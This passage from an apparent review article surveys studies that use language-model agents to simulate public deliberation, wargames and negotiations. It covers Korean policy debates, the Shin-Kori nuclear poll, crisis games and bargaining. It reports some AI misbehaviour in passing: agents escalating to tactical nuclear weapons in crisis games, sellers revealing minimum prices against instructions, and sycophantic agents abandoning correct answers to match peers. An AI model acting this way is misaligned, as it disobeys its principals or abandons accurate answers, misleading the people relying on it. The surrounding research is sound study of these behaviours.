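| Easier home loans before housing quotas | 53 | 98 | 50 | 5.70 | 5.55 |

On most questions, an even split became near-unanimity whether or not the agents could see one another. For five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room across the whole 90% confidence interval. For the sixth, Qwen 3.8 Flash, the interval ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

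When the researchers only repeated the survey, without any speaking turns, 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers changed but the rooms stayed close to evenly split. The lopsided results therefore probably came from the agents' own arguments. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which also uses a solo run for comparison, attributes changes in such a run to the model's earlier text and to its prior, the answer it would tend to give anyway.

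The model's answer without a detailed persona did not predict well where the rooms ended. The prompt "You are a South Korean citizen" is close to the one Taubenfeld and colleagues used for their Default agent, but on climate adaptation and renewable technology the rooms moved in the opposite direction from the answers this prompt produced, towards the side that most of the detailed personas had chosen. Only about 3% of personas took the other side, preferring renewable energy to climate adaptation, so the researchers had to use some of them in several rooms.

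Equal averages can hide peer influence, because peers might push one room towards a policy and another away from it. To check, the researchers compared individual rooms and subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Beyond that difference, seeing peers changed the final count by 0.32 agents per room on average, and by 1.20 on the question about penalties, where the personas were most divided.

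The sealed monologue shows that most of the movement didn't require an exchange, but it can't rule out that agents respond to their peers when there is one. One model plays every participant, so an agent's peers may mostly make the arguments it would have written for itself. An agent could respond to arguments from either source and end with the same opinion.

### Good discussions without persuasion

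A reader of the debates would see few signs of this. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the turns on qualities such as justification and respect. The share of turns that responded to a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. But the monologues scored 2.15 out of 3 for justification, compared with 1.95 for the debates, and were about equally respectful. Two of the researchers also scored a sample by hand and often disagreed with each other and with the models about justification, so the monologues' small advantage means little. Still, the scores show that a well-argued transcript is poor evidence of persuasion.

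The researchers see more promise in using such debates to collect arguments for people to read. On average, an agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. For this use, the agents' arguments must include those that matter to the public, but the agents don't have to change their minds realistically. The surveys recorded only opinions, so they couldn't test whether the agents raised those arguments.

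### Restating a starting position

In another version of the debates, the researchers added a line to the prompt telling each agent, before its first turn, which side it supported. This prevented most of the switching between sides. The share of agents who changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6 Sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models. Having agents argue for their side in an opening statement reduced switching about as much.

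The line appeared only in the first round, and the researchers found that the agent's own turns carried its effect forward. In a separate run with GPT-6 Sol, no agent left the side it had argued for in its opening. That remained true when they hid one like-minded peer's turns from the final survey, but when they hid the agent's own turns instead, 47% of agents reported the other side. The agents' apparent firmness therefore depended heavily on their being able to reread what they had said.

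*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction on a different task. Models that received advice changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they couldn't. Shao's reminders had much less effect in the card task. A policy preference may be easier to keep than a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, because no line of reasoning shows that the preference is wrong.

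Omar's agent may also simply follow the restated line, "You support the library", as an instruction about what to write, whatever it makes of Ruth's arguments. The researchers couldn't separate this explanation from several others, including a tendency to stay consistent and the possibility that agents persuade themselves by repeatedly writing reasons.

### The Shin-Kori poll

South Korean president Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 having promised to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The work was already 28.8% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, about $1.4 billion. Moon suspended construction and, after public criticism, asked a panel of citizens to recommend what to do.

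According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500, of whom 471 completed the process. The panel received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side, watched online lectures and could ask experts questions. From October 13 to 15 they met in Cheonan for presentations, question sessions and four hour-long discussions in groups of nine or ten. Many participants complained that an hour was too short, partly because each group had to spend some of it agreeing on questions for the experts.

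The final vote was 59.5% for resuming construction and 40.5% for stopping. Moon accepted the result, and work resumed. In the same survey, 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, so the panel had not simply taken the industry's side. The head of the commission running the poll said that many participants in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

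The last three days changed the overall balance very little. Among participants who took a side, 59.3% favoured resuming construction before the meeting and 59.2% did afterwards. But *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), which follows individual participants, shows that many of them made up their minds.

| Opinion before the meeting | Halt afterwards | Resume afterwards | Undecided afterwards |
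|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (153 people) | 147 | 3 | 3 |
| Resume (209 people) | 8 | 198 | 3 |
| Undecided (109 people) | 36 | 64 | 9 |

Only 11 of the 362 people who arrived with a side switched to the other. Of the 109 who arrived undecided, 100 chose a side, splitting in roughly the same proportion as everyone else. The meeting therefore produced many new opinions without much convergence.

### The simulated panel

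For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from records of the poll's first survey. The agents matched the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age, but the main prompt contained only a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered a survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction, among those who took a side. For the last column, the researchers told agents which side their real counterparts took in the first survey.

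| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, position restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
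| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real verdict, and four of them had that majority before the debate began. The debate moved the result by up to 18 points in the simulations, compared with a tenth of a point among people. Support for resuming construction fell sharply with Luna and Qwen but rose by more than ten points with GPT-4.1 mini.

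Much of the error therefore came from the agents' starting opinions and their reaction to the summaries. Reading the summaries reduced support for resuming in five of the six models, while the real panel's support rose slightly during its own much longer information stage. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, at about 340 Korean characters each. They kept the lengths equal and varied the order, but the case for halting ends with the argument that the long-term risk outweighs the money already spent, which answers the other side's opening point. The case for resuming has no such reply. A different pair of summaries might have moved the agents less, or in the opposite direction.

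Between 14% and 35% of agents also changed sides after the debate, compared with 3% of the human participants who had arrived with a side. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the agents had no undecided option, so those with no clear preference had to pick a side each time. Merely repeating a survey changed between 5% and 30% of answers, depending on the model.

As in the policy debates, the sealed monologues gave results similar to those of the debates. For four models, the two ended within three points of each other. The largest difference was about nine points, for Claude Haiku.

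Restating people's first answers brought every model closer to the real result, mostly because agents took the side they were given. When that side conflicted with the answer an agent had given after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% of agents ended on the side they had been told to support. This is more realistic in one respect, since real participants also tended to keep their side. But a planner can't learn from agents that follow an instruction whether the meeting would have changed anyone's mind.

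All six models correctly reported the real poll's outcome when asked directly. If that knowledge had affected the simulation, it should have pushed the agents towards resuming. When the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, no panel came more than two points closer to the real result, and support for resuming in Luna's panel fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. Familiarity with the case may have made some simulations look more accurate than they would be for a new decision, the kind a planner would want to simulate.

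### Labelling the source of an argument

The researchers then tested directly whether agents yield to one another. They showed each agent one argument against the side it had chosen after reading the summaries. The text was the same whether the label attributed it to the agent's own last turn, an expert, another participant or nobody. The table shows the percentage of agents that moved to the side the argument supported.

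| Model | Another participant | Expert | No label | Own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

In every model, an argument labelled as coming from another participant moved fewer agents than the same argument without a label. If agents were simply going along with their peers, the labelled argument should have moved more of them. Some of the switches that followed a participant's argument may not reflect persuasion, since agents also change their answers when they see no new argument.

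The high figures for "own last turn" fit the experiment with hidden turns. An agent that appears to have just argued for halting construction will usually report that it supports halting. This looks more like staying consistent than weighing an argument. The result for the expert label is harder to explain, because people normally give an expert's argument more weight than an anonymous one. Perhaps the model treats any text attributed to someone else as that person's opinion, but treats unlabelled text as background or as its own.

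### When agents do follow one another

Other experiments have found the reverse. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied agents that had given different answers to the same question and could see each other's. With a Qwen model on a general knowledge test, agents adopted the other's answer more often than they kept their own, by 61 percentage points. The gap fell to 2 points when the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose. Most of the models tested favoured the other agent's answer, though a Mistral model kept its own more often on arithmetic problems.

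These models were smaller and older, and the questions had correct answers. If two agents give different answers to an arithmetic problem, at least one is wrong, so both have a reason to reconsider. But one citizen's support for nuclear power doesn't show that an opponent has made a mistake.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in one experiment that agents changed their answers both on their own and in response to peers. Five GPT-4o agents answered exam questions, and the researchers studied the questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer, agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to match a peer's when the agent saw only the others' choices. Without the first step, the researchers would have mistaken much of the change that agents made on their own for peer influence.

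The wording of such a control also affects the result. In a further test by Hao and colleagues, 16.7% of answers changed after an instruction to reconsider, compared with 8.8% after a neutral request to answer again. A control that encourages agents to doubt themselves may therefore make peer influence look smaller than it is.

Exchange may matter most when the model has no settled answer. In Shao's card task, hiding peers' messages removed most of the consensus in chat mode, where the model often failed to solve the puzzle alone. It removed little in reasoning mode. In the Korean debates, the models ran without reasoning, yet on most questions their agents moved towards one policy without any exchange. Peers made the most difference on environmental penalties, where the personas started out divided. This explanation is tentative because GPT-6 Sol had only one question with such an initial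 division.

The Korean results are evidence against sycophancy towards other agents causing most of the agreement in these policy debates, because the agents' opinions moved almost as far when there were no other agents to respond to. They are much weaker evidence about other settings. Every simulated group had six agents, the policy questions came from one country, and the real meeting had moderators and experts that the simulation lacked. The researchers also had no individual records from the later surveys, so they could compare the panels' overall results but couldn't check whether each agent changed its mind when its human counterpart did.

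## Crisis games and disputes: simulated conflict and negotiation

Wargames put people in charge of an imagined crisis to find out what they would do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a wargame in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game. The simulated teams chose many of the same actions as the experts, but their members rarely disagreed with one another.

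The players act as senior US officials advising the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. Each team first chooses rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled defence system. In the second part, the system has killed members of the Chinese militia, and the team picks a response from a list that includes diplomacy, cyber operations and military attack. The president has asked the players to protect American lives first, then the ships, and to avoid escalation.

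Teams could choose any number of the 21 available actions. For 16 of these actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5's teams and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first part, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system choose targets, as long as a person decided whether to shoot.

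### Discussions without argument

A single model wrote each team's whole discussion as a script for six officials. The officials made short statements and seldom responded to earlier ones except to agree, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". In one GPT-3.5 discussion, the first speaker recommends holding fire unless fired upon and having a person make the final decision to shoot. The next four speakers agree, and the chair announces a consensus.

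The discussions improved with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but any disagreement was brief. In one GPT-4 script, a military officer proposes letting the system fire automatically. The next speaker warns that this could cause accidental escalation, and the officer never defends the idea. In another, a diplomat prefers to hold fire at all costs but concedes in the same sentence that this may be impractical.

The scripts' short length may partly explain the harmony within them, which sycophancy towards users doesn't readily explain. In each script, six people had to settle several questions in about 1,050 words, and most of them speak only once in the printed excerpts. The researchers judged the discussions by reading them and did not count disagreements, so we don't know how large the gap with the experts was.

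The players' discussions stayed harmonious when the prompt stressed that they must discuss the options to reach an agreement. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction asks for agreement as well as discussion. In a more revealing test, the prompt described every player as a strict pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed the teams' choices. If such extreme descriptions have so little effect on a team's decisions, ordinary differences in age or career are unlikely to start an argument.

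GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions but wrote the poorest discussions. Similar choices are therefore weak evidence that a simulated team deliberated as the experts did. This limits the simulations' use to planners, who often run wargames to learn why officials rejected an option, because the simulated discussions contain few rejections.

With all three models, longer discussions also led teams to choose more actions, which moved them further from the human average. We would expect this if speakers kept adding options and nobody argued for removing any, although the researchers didn't test this. One GPT-4 team chose both to hold fire unless fired upon and to hold fire unless the president approved shooting, so it is unclear whether a ship under attack may shoot back.

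### Harmony within a team and force outside it

Officials who are courteous and never contradict one another can still agree to use force against China. Lamparth and colleagues scored each team's aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions it chose from the number of aggressive ones. Teams scored higher when the model wrote a discussion before giving their decision than when it gave only the decision. Adding the discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

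A later study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), used newer models, different games and less experienced players. It gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of US students in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one in the Arctic. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students little or no more often than chance. But each role seems to have had only one student group, and two groups of students might also have disagreed often.

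The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning, but all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. A cooperative explanation can therefore accompany a harsher action. The students escalated too, so the escalation isn't a clear difference between models and people.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games as leaders of rival powers, with options ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

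The design of the game may explain much of this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players describe their moves freely and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they note that their game differed from Payne's in both goals and format, so they can't say which mattered. The two studies show that models can refuse to give way to an enemy, but because neither had human players, they can't show whether models do so more often than real leaders.

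An earlier experiment also suggests that goals strongly affect outcomes. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, simulated two countries that wanted the same province. They told some leaders to avoid war at all costs (doves) and others to pursue their aims even if this meant starting a war (hawks). Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan game had no such effect, perhaps because their prompts described characters without changing the team's goals. But the hawks' instructions nearly specify the result, so the experiment is better evidence that agents follow orders than that they simulate hawkish people well.

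### A dispute about a basketball jersey

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, studied a more ordinary conflict between a buyer and a seller. The buyer paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew and says the seller sent the wrong one. The seller denies it, and each has posted a hostile review of the other. They negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies until one accepts an offer or walks away.

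The human conversations came from KODIS, a public collection of role-played disputes. Kwon and colleagues compared 248 of these with 250 generated by each of four models. They gave each agent a personality and a set of priorities, drawn so that the agents as a group resembled the human participants.

A classifier scored the anger in every turn from 0 to 1. The researchers compared average anger across conversations. They also compared how anger changed over time, using a method that can match two conversations even if anger rises earlier in one. To measure mirroring, they compared the wording of each turn with that of the other speaker's next few turns, adjusting for how similar the two speakers' language was in general.

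For strategy, GPT-4.1 labelled the remarks in each conversation. "You wanted this for your nephew" appeals to interests, "The policy doesn't allow refunds" to rights, and "I'll post something worse" to power. Other labels covered proposals, concessions and facts. The researchers compared the mix of labels in different conversations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Two human conversations differed by 0.127 on average, and the strategy gap in the table is the change in this average when one of the two conversations came from a model. The mirroring gap is the difference between a model's score and the human score of 0.311. Each model's anger level is the human level plus the model's reported gap.

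| | Average anger | Mirroring gap | Strategy gap | Conversations ending in a walkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | – | – | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.004 | 0.103 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.011 | 0.125 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.102 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people in mirroring and in both measures of anger, and Claude came closest in strategy. Even GPT-4.1's small mirroring gap was statistically significant. All the models were angrier than people, and their conversations varied less in how anger rose and fell.

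The anger scores may exaggerate the difference. In one of Claude's conversations, the seller says "I understand your concern" and offers to withdraw a review in return for an apology and the removal of the buyer's review. The classifier gave this turn an anger score of 0.90, perhaps because the seller also complains about damage to their business. A model that politely restates its grievance in every turn could therefore receive high anger scores.

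Claude had the highest anger score, yet its agents never walked away, while Gemini's agents walked away in more than half of their conversations. Anger in the text is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulated dispute will end in a settlement. Counting threats wouldn't predict the outcome either, because Claude used a very human mix of strategies and still produced no failures.

The human participants were also acting, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. None of them had really lost $75 or had a dying nephew waiting for a present. People in a real dispute might be angrier or more willing to walk away, so the models' extra anger could be more realistic than it looks.

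### Fewer refusals and one-sided deals

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) paid 216 people according to their gains in a trading game, which gave them more reason to bargain seriously. They then had models play from the same starting positions. Three players each hold coloured chips and mostly don't know what the chips are worth to the others. One player proposes a swap, such as three red chips for two blue, and the other two accept or refuse.

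In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gains and model agents up to 62%. But the models made cautious offers that left plenty for the other side, and other agents usually accepted them, while people refused one another's offers more often. A program written for the game made much more selfish offers, which were often refused. Groups of these programs still earned the most, between 74% and 80% of the maximum across the game's versions, so refusals are a normal part of successful bargaining.

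This experiment also suggests that agents may refuse less because they receive better offers, rather than because they are unwilling to say no. Showing agents the offers that people made, and checking whether they refuse the same ones people did, would help separate these explanations. The experiment used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models may behave differently.

Agents can also agree to deals in which one side gives up nearly everything. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models bargaining over a house. The buyer would pay at most $235,000, and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. The median human price was $230,000, the midpoint. With GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini it was $225,000, so the buyer got the whole benefit of the deal. Sellers played by several of the models often revealed their minimum price early, against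 instructions.

Shah and colleagues also calculated a rigidity index from the timing of concessions. It is near 1 when a bargainer concedes in one short burst and near 0 when the concessions are spread out. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1 mini's buyer scored 0.008, which the researchers interpret as over-compliance. But that buyer's offers centred on $225,000, the price it paid, so it probably conceded very little. The seller made the concessions. The prices are clearer evidence than the index, because the index can also fall close to zero when offers barely change.

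Which side benefited also depended on the model and the prompt. When the researchers varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, GPT-4.1 nano's deals often closed at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller, even when the seller was in the weaker position. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a similar failure to use an advantage. Its agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted, but when only one side had been told the other's preferences, the informed side often gave up more and got less in return. Opening offers largely determined the final deal.

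### Negotiations that almost never succeed

In one set of simulations, agents agreed far too little. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents spend up to 15 turns negotiating a regulation on bank trading or emergency electricity cuts. On each turn, an agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. An authority would decide whatever remained unresolved. When agents kept no structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement.

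Agents that wrote themselves short notes on concessions and open issues reached agreement in 116 of 135 runs with Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. Headings such as "my concessions" could have encouraged them to concede. But giving agents ready-made notes of the same kind had no effect, so writing the notes seems to have mattered more than having the information.

Some failures did not look hostile. In the electricity negotiations, DeepSeek agents with reasoning switched on softened their positions in 93% of runs, yet all 15 runs ended without a deal. Under Andric's rules, agents whose proposals had nearly converged still failed if they kept choosing "counterproposal", and they lost nothing by waiting for the authority. These rules only partly explain the result, because simple programs that followed textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules.

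Andric compares these results with negotiated rulemaking, in which a US agency invites affected groups to negotiate a regulation before adopting it. Roughly a third of these negotiations reach full consensus. The comparison is loose because Andric also counted partial compromises as agreements, but neither version of the simulation looks realistic. Agents almost never agreed without notes, while the Gemini and DeepSeek groups agreed in 84 of 90 runs with them. A small change in what agents write down can therefore move a simulation from too little agreement to too much.

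### How too few refusals distort a forecast

Suppose a planner wants to know whether five public bodies will all approve a deal to pay for Ruth's library. As a rough refusal rate, we can use a figure Andric cites from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People refuse about 16% of the time. If each body independently refuses at that rate, the chance that all five accept is 0.84⁵, or 42%. If the simulated bodies refuse only 4% of the time, the forecast is 0.96⁵, or 82%. An error of 12 percentage points in the refusal rate therefore produces an error of 40 points in the forecast.

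If the five bodies can consider up to three drafts, with the same chances each time, the real talks would fail about 20% of the time and the simulated ones about 0.6%. The planner might reasonably decide from the simulation that the town doesn't need a backup plan.

In real talks, parties often refuse together, because a bad draft can offend several of them at once. This would raise the chance that the real talks succeed on the first draft above 42%, and make the forecast less wrong. The error can also go the other way, as it would for a mediator who used Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict walkouts in disputes like the one over the jersey.

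## Mixed models, assigned dissenters and training on human talk: attempts to restore disagreement

A designer whose simulated groups agree too readily can change the prompts, the models or the training. Prompts are the easiest to change, but their effects are hard to predict. Telling agents to defend their starting answers reduced consensus only somewhat in the card task, while restating agents' positions stopped most of the switching in the Korean policy debates. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) instead gave each member of a simulated policy panel a different model.

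### A different model for each panel member

Sela addresses artificial consensus, where agents choose the same policy whatever values they are assigned. The paper identifies two causes. Copies of one model tend to favour the same options even when their prompts differ, because they share training. Agents with a minority view may also drop it after reading the majority's arguments, which Sela calls debate capture.

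In each run, three agents argued for three policies. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the policies without seeing one another's answers. Each evaluator had an assigned value, such as security, pragmatism or simplicity. In the single-model runs, Mistral 7B played every role. In the mixed runs, a different small model played each evaluator.

One scenario, on child welfare, offered a choice between intensive support to keep families together, placing children outside the home, and the standard service with its large caseloads. Sela expected intensive support to dominate because it offers families the most help. The other was a housing crisis, with a closer contest between rent control, looser building rules and public housing paid for by new taxes.

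To measure agreement, Sela counted the first-choice votes for the most popular policy, *v*, and calculated

concentration = (*v* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

where 7/3 is the number of votes each policy would get in a perfectly even split. (The printed formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the published values fit the unrounded version.) A 3–2–2 vote scores 14% and a unanimous one 100%. The last column of the table converts the average scores back into votes.

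| Scenario | Panel | Concentration | Votes for the leading policy, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | One model | 70.9% | 5.6 |
| | Mixed models | 46.1% | 4.5 |
| Housing | One model | 46.0% | 4.5 |
| | Mixed models | 22.9% | 3.4 |

The leading policy therefore lost about one vote in seven when models were mixed. These are large effects by the usual standards (rank-biserial correlations of 0.58 for child welfare and 0.50 for housing). If we picked one run of each kind at random, the single-model panel would be more concentrated about 79% of the time for child welfare and 75% for housing, counting ties as half. The most frequent winner on housing also changed. Public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs but only 12 of the 35 mixed runs, while rent control won 15 of the mixed runs.

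It is less clear that the new disagreement came from the assigned values. Mistral 7B, the model behind those wins for public housing, also played the pragmatist in the mixed panels, where it chose public housing 91% of the time. It may favour that policy regardless of its prompt. Three evaluators in the mixed panels were assigned the same value, security, but behaved differently, which Sela takes as evidence that the choice of model matters. This is also a problem for simulating people, since two agents with the same values can disagree just because different companies trained them. Rotating every model through every role would separate the effect of the model from that of the assigned value, but Sela's experiment kept each model in one role.

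Sela attributes much of the remaining agreement on child welfare to debate capture, because rewriting the policies to sound equally attractive made no real difference. But every evaluator read the debate. We would need a run in which they ranked the policies without reading it to tell how much it influenced them. People might also largely agree that the intensive programme is best, but Sela had no human panel to test this.

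### Checking whether agents argue from their assigned values

Sela next tried to give more weight to evaluators that stayed in role. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning, but not its ranking, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the reasoning fitted the assigned value. A first choice normally earned a policy two points and a second choice one. Sela multiplied these points by the score, so a first choice from an evaluator scoring 0.6 was worth 1.2 points.

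On child welfare, this coherence check reduced concentration further, from 46.1% to 40.8%, because some evaluators who sided with the majority had low scores. On housing, however, concentration rose from 22.9% to 26.6%. The evaluators assigned to performance and risk-taking had the highest scores there, and both usually chose looser building rules. Rewarding faithful reasoning can therefore reduce disagreement if the most faithful agents agree with each other.

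The scores also show that little of the disagreement was clearly about values. Sela listed pairs of values that should conflict, such as security and risk-taking. In both scenarios, the two evaluators disagreed while both arguing from their assigned values in only 34.3% of these pairs. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores, but both judges may have rewarded evaluators for repeating their role's typical words. For example, an evaluator assigned to security can easily call a family programme "stable" and "proven" even if its argument is weak.

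### Setting how agreeable each agent is

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, kept the models the same and varied how willing agents were to agree. They define an agent as sycophantic when it agrees too much with another agent, putting harmony ahead of its own job in the debate. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match another agent's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a confident or well-written answer without checking it.

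They measured the problem in three ways. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates that fail to end with every agent right, among those that begin with the agents divided and at least one of them right. The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The sycophancy score is GPT-5 mini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far an agent echoed others without reasoning for itself.

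On a test of common sense, agents with higher sycophancy scores also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. The two measures partly overlap, which weakens this evidence, because the judge's instructions listed changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues then wrote eight prompts, ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". The troublemaker prompt instructs the agent to be accurate and honest even if that means disagreeing, but doesn't tell it to oppose anyone. The most extreme peacemaker prompt makes pleasing the other agents the main goal. The researchers tried every combination of prompts for pairs of debaters running on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

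| Pair, common-sense test | No added prompt | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

Two peacemakers gave the worst result for the Qwen pair. The best of its 45 combinations got about three more questions right out of 1,200 than the ordinary prompt, which could easily be chance. The best Qwen and Llama pair consisted of two troublemakers, while the best group of three combined a peacemaker with troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend such a mixture, arguing that some agreeableness helps agents adopt another agent's correct answer.

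The evidence against very agreeable debaters is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture. Differences were larger on MMLU Pro, a harder test, where the best and worst combinations were up to 5.9 percentage points apart. But on the common-sense test, a Qwen agent answering alone scored 85.5%, more than the best combination of either pair in the table. Changing a judge's agreeableness made little difference.

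These results measure whether agents reach correct answers, but a simulated public is meant to reproduce what real people would conclude. Suppose Omar is right that the county won't pay for the library, and Ruth still believes it will when the discussion ends. This counts as a failure in the collapse rate, just as it would if both had ended up wrong. But if the real Ruth and Omar would have stayed divided, a simulation should reproduce that. The most accurate mixture of agents could also imitate people poorly, since two thirds of the participants in the card task were still wrong after their discussion.

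### Hostility on demand

Designers can also tell agents to cause trouble. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave each participant in simulated online discussions a 30% chance of being a troll, someone who provokes others on purpose. The other agents didn't know who the trolls were. Six open models continued real discussions that had turned hostile, and a separate program scored how toxic their comments were.

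A simple prompt was enough to make the trolls toxic, although they were sometimes stereotypical and unsubtle. The other participants ignored them when given basic instructions. When the researchers told participants to respond to toxic comments, the ordinary participants became more toxic even without trolls present, and their toxicity now rose with the number of trolls. Llama 8B was the only model whose discussions clearly became more hostile over time.

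Models can produce open conflict, but here most of it depended on two instructions, one to provoke and one to react. Tsirmpas and colleagues also found that, for four of the six models, the instruction to react moved the amount of wording repeated between comments in a discussion further from the human pattern. Toxicity is also a poor measure of disagreement, since people can insult someone they agree with.

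The instructions did not fix every outcome. In one discussion, other participants defended a troll without being assigned that position, arguing that the facilitator, an agent managing the discussion, had gone too far. But the researchers had decided how many trolls to expect and how participants should react to them, so the overall level of hostility is weak evidence of how often real discussions turn hostile.

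### Training on human conversations

A designer can avoid choosing a level of conflict by training models on human conversations. Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on the *DEBATE* conversations. Each model learned to predict a participant's next message from what that participant knew at the time. The researchers then simulated complete discussions for groups left out of the training, on both familiar and new topics.

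The earlier comparison found that agents converged more than people, but it covered only seven questions with established scientific answers. This version of the study adds a test with 104 questions on familiar topics, and the untrained models still converged more than people. Drift towards a scientific answer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of a group's opinions, before and after training. More negative numbers mean more convergence.

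| Topics | Opinions | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Public | −0.085 | −0.179 → −0.106 | −0.326 → −0.145 | −0.348 → −0.118 |
| | Private | −0.096 | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.476 → −0.222 |
| New | Public | −0.113 | −0.101 → −0.083 | −0.458 → −0.265 | −0.556 → −0.252 |
| | Private | −0.081 | −0.468 → −0.116 | −0.673 → −0.298 | −0.624 → −0.201 |

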